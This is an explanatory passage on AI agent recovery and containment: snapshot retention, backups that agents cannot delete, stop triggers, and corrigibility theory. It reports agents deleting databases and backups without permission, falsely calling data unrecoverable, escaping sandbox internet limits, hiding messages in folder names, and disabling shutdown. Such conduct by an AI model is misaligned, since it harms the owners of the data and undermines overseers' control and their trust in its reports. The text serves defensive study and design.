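Most research on joint snapshots assumes that a failed process simply stops. Elnozahy and colleagues explicitly exclude failures in which a process keeps running but behaves wrongly. Under their assumption, the latest joint snapshot is always good, so the system can delete all earlier ones to save space. An operator who did this with corrupted agents would keep only the latest snapshot, which would probably contain the fault.

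The operator therefore has to keep snapshots for longer. Let a be the fault's age when someone discovers it, and I the interval between snapshots. The storage time R must satisfy

R ≥ a + I

The extra interval is needed because the last clean snapshot may be almost a full interval older than the fault. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot every Sunday, and a poisoned note enters an agent's memory on a Saturday. The next day's snapshot contains the note, so the last clean copy is from the previous Sunday, six days before the note. If someone finds the note after three weeks, that copy is 27 days old. An operator who keeps snapshots for exactly three weeks has already deleted it, but keeping them for 28 days would have been enough.

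Nobody knows in advance how long a fault will go unnoticed, but past incidents give a rough idea. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its three break-ins more than two months after it happened, so two months of snapshots would not go back far enough for a fault that took as long to find.

Some common tools keep far less by default. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent system Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and leaves out files larger than 10 megabytes. It takes at most one snapshot of a folder per conversation turn. If an agent changes files in every turn and a turn takes three minutes, 20 snapshots cover about an hour. LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no limit by default, which avoids the problem until storage fills up.

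Keeping fewer of the older snapshots lets an operator store a longer history in the same space. An operator could keep hourly snapshots for two days, daily ones for two months and weekly ones for a year, which comes to about 160 sets. Restoring after a fault discovered five weeks late would then lose up to one extra day of good work, and after one discovered five months late, up to an extra week. The system has to delete joint snapshots as complete sets. If it deleted A's copy from Monday and B's from Tuesday, neither day would have a complete set left.

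### Backups that an agent cannot delete

Keeping snapshots for a year is no use if the agent can delete them. Two well-known incidents of this kind ended very differently.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, without his permission. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit spokesman Patrick Purvis said that the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had made up the answer. Replit has since made its agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. Giving the owner a list of available snapshots directly from the backup system would be safer, because the agent that caused the damage is an unreliable source on whether it is permanent.

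PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms, was less well protected. An agent working on an assigned task deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*. The article's author works for Commvault, which sells backup products, so he has an interest in the lesson he draws. He reports no sign of an outside attacker. When the founder later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. A language model can write a plausible confession whatever the real cause, so its reply is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. For recovery, it matters that the agent had enough access to delete both the data and the backups.

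The number of backups makes no difference if one credential can delete them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that an agent uses its credential to delete everything within reach. If the database and three backups are all within reach, the chance of losing everything is still 1%. If the backups need a separate credential with its own, independent 1% chance of misuse, the chance of losing both the database and the backups falls to

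0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The calculation fails if the two credentials are not really independent. An agent may find the backup credential in a settings file, or a single administrator's account may be able to reset both. An operator should therefore list everything an agent can delete, including what it could delete with any other credential it can obtain, and make sure that at least one full set of backups is not on the list.

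Some backup systems go further and let nobody, including agents, delete a backup. The database company Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes backups that even the account administrator cannot alter or delete. Snowflake sells this feature, but its argument is sound. An agent needs wide access to be useful, and ordinary backups in the same account fall under the same access rules. But nobody can remove a password or a customer's private data from an undeletable backup either, so each one needs an expiry date that fits the storage time calculated above.

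The power to restore also needs protection, because an agent that can start a restore could erase a week of good work or undo a repair that conflicted with its goals. The agent may ask for a restore, but the protected core or a person should decide whether to run it.

### What should trigger a restore-all

A large group of agents produces frequent false alarms even if each agent rarely does. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm that day is

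1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

A rule that stops everything on any alarm would therefore trigger on about 70% of days even if nothing were wrong.

The lost computing time would be bearable. If every agent loses 15 minutes to each false restore, the group loses 300 hours of work, about 1% of what 1,200 agents do in a day. The other effects are worse. Someone has to reconcile payments and messages with the outside world after each restore, and operators who face a false emergency five days a week may make the trigger less sensitive, as with safe mode. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) noted that people quickly notice and repair a detector that reports nonexistent errors, while one that misses real errors can go on doing so unnoticed. Operators may therefore end up with too few alarms.

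Requiring several alarms greatly reduces the problem. With the same numbers, two or more agents would raise a false alarm within the same clock hour on about 3% of days, and three or more only about once in six years. But as with missed check-ins, the alarms may not be independent. A faulty update to the monitoring program could set off hundreds at once. Waiting for more alarms also gives a real fault time to reach more agents.

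It helps to set a higher threshold for restoring than for stopping. Freezing the agents for ten minutes is a small loss, and the operator can reverse it by letting them continue, whereas a restore discards work and creates the risks of replay. One alarm could put a single agent into safe mode, several alarms could freeze the group, and a restore could wait until a person confirms the fault.

The person deciding may also delay, so the procedure needs a default. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI introduced in August. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore leads to a pause, as it should in a check that fails closed.

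### How much to stop

| What stops | When it is enough | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent has sent and changed nothing that others use since the fault began | Agents that it misled earlier |
| Every agent that the fault could have reached | The message log is complete | Agents that communicated by other routes |
| Every agent that uses a certain model, tool or service | The fault is in the shared part | Faults that have already spread beyond it |
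| The whole group | Nobody knows where the fault began or how far it has spread | Programs and effects outside the group |

If a fault spreads quickly, it makes sense to stop the whole group first and then release the agents that the investigation clears. Stopping one agent first and widening the stop later gives the fault time to spread. Agents that run essential services should go into their restricted state instead of stopping.

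OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by stopping only some types of activity. It paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code, and examined each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI said that this "did not halt all research".

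OpenAI restarted work in stages. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to examine the models' behaviour and test the safeguards, and it prioritised moving safety research into the secured environments. Help Net Security reported that a significant amount of other work was still waiting for upgraded environments in August. A partial stop like this keeps useful work going, but someone has to decide correctly which activities are dangerous.

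### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A month later, an incident in a training run led OpenAI to a broader stop. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. On September 20, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to reach other search engines failed. The agent then guessed which benchmark the task came from and searched that benchmark's data for the answer.

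When this did not help either, it tested the network and found a gap in the restrictions that let it send questions to a public chatbot. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four it asked how to get wider web access.

The monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times the 30 minutes in the August rule. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) is imprecise in saying that the "kill switch" failed, because the manual stop did work, though late. Clear instructions would have avoided part of the delay, because staff would have known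 to act when the automatic stop did not happen instead of assuming that all was well.

OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company extended the stop from the affected run to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Before resuming, it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system's defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour. This is harsher than restoring an earlier snapshot of the model, but it avoids having to find a clean one.

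OpenAI announced on October 23 that training and internal use of the models had resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which fits a start on September 20, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own settings, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. If OpenAI had closed only the gap from September 20, it would have restarted training with these other routes still open. The company said it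 had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" use while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out more difficult routes.

OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during the training of its frontier models. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. By then, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the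 public had only OpenAI's word for them.

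## Whether containment can be guaranteed

OpenAI could close the escape routes that its agents and outside reviewers had found, but a guarantee of containment would also have to cover routes nobody has found. There are two theoretical arguments that such a guarantee is impossible. One is about the limits of checking a program before it runs, and the other is about agents that have a reason to defeat the check.

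### The argument from computability

The argument has three premises:

1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will do harm.
2. A self-modifying agent may turn itself into any program.
3. Containing the agent requires deciding whether each new version will do harm.

Nobody can therefore guarantee containment. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make this argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. They assume that such a machine can run any program that any computer can run. A coding agent with a shell already meets this condition without being superintelligent, because it can write and run programs of any kind.

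The first premise builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always tell whether a program will do harm.
2. Take any program T and build a new program that runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
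3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

A self-edit could create the same problem. Suppose an agent adds code that checks each even number from 4 upwards and deletes the company's backups if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742 that no such number exists. A guardian would have to settle that question to predict whether the code will ever delete the backups.

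### Refusing what nobody can check

A sensible guardian would reject that edit because it contains a command to delete backups. It doesn't need to determine whether the command would ever run. The third premise requires the guardian to judge every program correctly, but a guardian only has to avoid accepting harmful programs, and it can reject any it cannot show to be safe.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, argues that although Rice's theorem rules out a checking procedure that works for every program, engineers deal with particular programs and can write them to be easier to check.

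The guardian will also refuse some harmless programs. If it accepted every harmless program and no harmful ones, it would be the procedure that Turing's result rules out. The edit with the even numbers is harmless if the search never ends.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, a technique that could reduce the number of refusals. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a certain rule, and a checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a self-modifying agent could find the proofs while the guardian stayed simple. Exo's preservation proof allows for such a guardian, since every later version keeps whatever property the guardian requires.

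Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world. CSER answers that designers could still design even a very capable system not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

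In the debate over whether containment can be proved, each side is right about a different part of today's agents. A proof might show that a harness sends all its network traffic through one gateway. But proving that a language model with billions of weights will give harmless advice is far beyond current methods, partly because nobody can define "harmless advice" precisely enough. A coding agent also spends much of its time running programs it has just written, and it would lose most of its usefulness if every program needed a proof.

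Another objection is that Turing's result concerns ideal computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. This offers little practical help, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Even very simple programs can run for a long time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an idealised machine with only five internal states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop.

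They also accept that an approximate check may be possible, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero. This conclusion is much milder than their title suggests. They note that people already run billions of programs without any proof of safety.

### Blocking actions instead of predicting them

A sandbox avoids the need for prediction. If it blocks the deletion of backups, it doesn't matter whether the agent's code ever reaches that command. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, because they count a machine as contained only if something stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise.

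Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One of his rules forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program at the first attempt to send a message. The monitor can enforce the rule without predicting what the program would have done later.

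Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules for which any violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only files on its list | Yes | The forbidden step is visible when the agent attempts it |
| The agent sends nothing after reading a private file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read the file |
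| The agent's messages reveal nothing about the private file | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different |
| Every customer who pays eventually receives the service | No | The service could always still come later |
| No customer waits longer than a minute | No | The monitor can stop the agent but not the clock |

An operator can replace the rule about revealing nothing with a stricter one that is enforceable, such as the ban on sending anything after reading the file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Monitors that can hold back actions or add their own can enforce a somewhat wider range of rules than Schneider's can. Systems that delay an agent's payments until its task passes a check are an example.

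The guarantee depends on three conditions, which resemble those for a protected core. The monitor must be able to stop the program, it must see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Seeing every step is probably the hardest. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote messages in folder names, so a ban on sending messages would have had to cover creating folders to stop them.

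Stopping a program never breaks a safety property, because a stopped program takes no forbidden actions. But if the program is stopped partway through a database migration, the half-finished migration can still do damage, and a rule that only forbids actions cannot prevent this.

The main defence of the computability argument is that a sandbox can block harm only if the harm is recognisable at the boundary. Suppose an agent in a hospital writes a table of drug doses. It has permission to write the file, and the monitor cannot distinguish a wrong dose from a correct one. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes an explicit operation that harms people, which would be easy to block, but most real harm comes from ordinary operations with bad contents. Snapshots help because someone can recognise the harm later and undo it, but only if the changes were inside the recovery boundary.

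An operator can therefore guarantee that an agent obeys a precise rule, such as connecting only to two specified addresses, as long as Schneider's conditions hold. The computability argument is compatible with such guarantees, but together with the problem of recognising harm, it rules out a general guarantee that a useful agent will never do harm.

### The argument from incentives

A program that might do anything is still unlikely to hit on the one flaw in a sandbox by chance. An agent with a reason to look for the flaw is more likely to find it. The argument from incentives has three premises:

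1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A restore would leave that goal less well served.
3. The agent can influence whether the restore happens.

The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the restore, for example by deleting snapshots or hiding a fault from the operator. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that almost any goal is better served if the agent keeps running and keeps that goal, so even an agent without a survival instinct can have this reason. Understanding that its designers meant to give it a different goal doesn't remove the reason, because the agent judges the correction by its current goal.

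Language models have no written goal that they maximise. Their behaviour comes from training and from the text they receive, so results about ideal goal-seekers may not apply to them. Some have still behaved as the first premise predicts. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got past their limits mainly to learn how their work was scored.

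The third premise can also be challenged. If the protected core holds the snapshots and the hosting system carries out the restore, the agent's reasons should not matter. But an agent with a motive may look for ways to break the assumptions behind a guarantee like Exo's. It can also try to mislead the people who decide whether to restore it. The Self-Healing Harness avoids the issue by assuming the agent is not working against it.

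Soares and colleagues would prefer to build a system that has no motive to resist its makers. They think it unwise to build one that wants to resist but cannot. They are just as sceptical about penalties for resisting, since these give the agent a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalty does not cover.

### Indifference to the button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study the simple case of a shutdown button and set five conditions, which Nayebi (2026) still uses to define corrigibility:

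1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to get the button pressed.
4. Any new version or helper that it creates also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down is not enough. Suppose it expects a value of 10 from continuing its work and gets 4 for shutting down. If someone is about to press the button, the agent gains by preventing this as long as it loses less than 6 in doing so. If the agent instead gets 15 for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving.

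The obvious remedy is to make both outcomes equally valuable. Let N be the value of normal work and S the value of a proper shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction f that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

Here E is the expected value. In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent's expected value is 10 either way. It shuts down when told to and will not give up any value to change the chance that someone presses the button.

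The design fails the fourth condition, which matters most for a self-modifying agent. Suppose the agent can choose between two new versions of its code. One keeps the shutdown routine and is worth 10 in normal work. The other drops it, runs slightly faster and is worth 10.01. Dropping the routine lowers S from 4 to −1,000, but f rises to 1,010.01 to compensate. The agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it chooses the version that cannot shut down.

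Another fault in the design is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so it values its prospects at 10. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions.

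### Learning without avoiding interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and reward can learn to avoid interruptions without planning. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. If each trip counts as one reward, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the work outside more important.

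Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. First, an interruption temporarily takes over the robot's choice of actions, so that it looks like the robot's own decision instead of an event in the world. Second, the robot needs a suitable learning method. Q-learning rates an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions can distort its ratings. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning agents are safely interruptible under certain conditions, which means that in the long run they behave as if nobody will interrupt them again. Sarsa needs a small change to become safely interruptible.

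Under one of the conditions, only some interruptions take effect at first, because the agent has to keep exploring and constant interruptions could prevent this. The share that takes effect then rises towards 100%. Pressing the button early in training may therefore do nothing, which is a problem for an emergency stop. The analysis also assumes that the designers chose the right reward. If they did not, the agent still won't learn to avoid the button, but it will learn the wrong task between interruptions.

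### When a veto is worth having

An agent might also accept a veto because it expects a better result if it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for approval, or switch itself off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4:

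| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0, because the person vetoes it | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 3.2 more than acting at once, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch working. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

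- The agent's goal is the person's benefit, and it is unsure what that requires.
- The person knows whether the action is good and vetoes it only if it is bad.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The agent cannot get the same information in another way.

Human error weakens the incentive. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 3.2 × e = 6 − 9.2e

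This is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 35%, so waiting is still better even if the person is often wrong. But if the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting for a perfect decision is worth 9.90. The agent then has a reason to wait only if the person is wrong less than about 0.8% of the time. An agent that has worked on a task for weeks may well become this confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

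*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any agent beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible.

The assumption about other sources of information is also fragile. An agent that could find out for itself whether the action is good might disable the switch, look for the answer and then decide. The agent's uncertainty also has to be about the right question. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and ask people, but still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

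### When an agent would edit away its acceptance

Suppose designers do produce an agent that accepts interruption. It might still remove this trait by editing itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ideal agents that can edit themselves in any way at any time:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. It does best by giving itself a goal that is always fully satisfied. A chess program of this kind would stop trying to win if it found a command that set its score to the maximum. It might then resist shutdown to keep enjoying that score, or it might not care.
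- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its present goal but ignores how an edit will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such edits, so it may lose its acceptance of interruption by accident.
- A **realistic** agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees the effects of its edits. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes only edits that serve this goal at least as well as no edit would.

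For a realistic agent, the result therefore depends on whether its goal supports accepting correction. If the agent values being correctable, it has a reason to remain so. If accepting correction is a separate rule that sometimes interferes with its goal, it has a reason to delete the rule. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

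This creates a problem for both earlier designs. An agent with the balanced rewards of Soares and colleagues could keep its goal intact and still drop its shutdown routine, because the routine has no value under that goal. In Orseau and Armstrong's design, the agent accepts interruptions because of its learning method, which a self-modifying agent may be able to edit. If a realistic version of the warehouse robot foresaw the rain, it would expect a reward of 0.6 from staying inside and 0.5 from going out, so it would gain by switching to a learning method that takes interruptions into account.

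Existing agents do not fit any of these types exactly, but accidentally losing a model's acceptance of interruption is a practical concern. Retraining could remove it, just as retraining removed a learned refusal in Irregular's tests. A guardian can check for this by interrupting a test copy of every new version. The check is less reliable for an agent that has dropped its acceptance on purpose, because it has a reason to stop when told to if it recognises the test.
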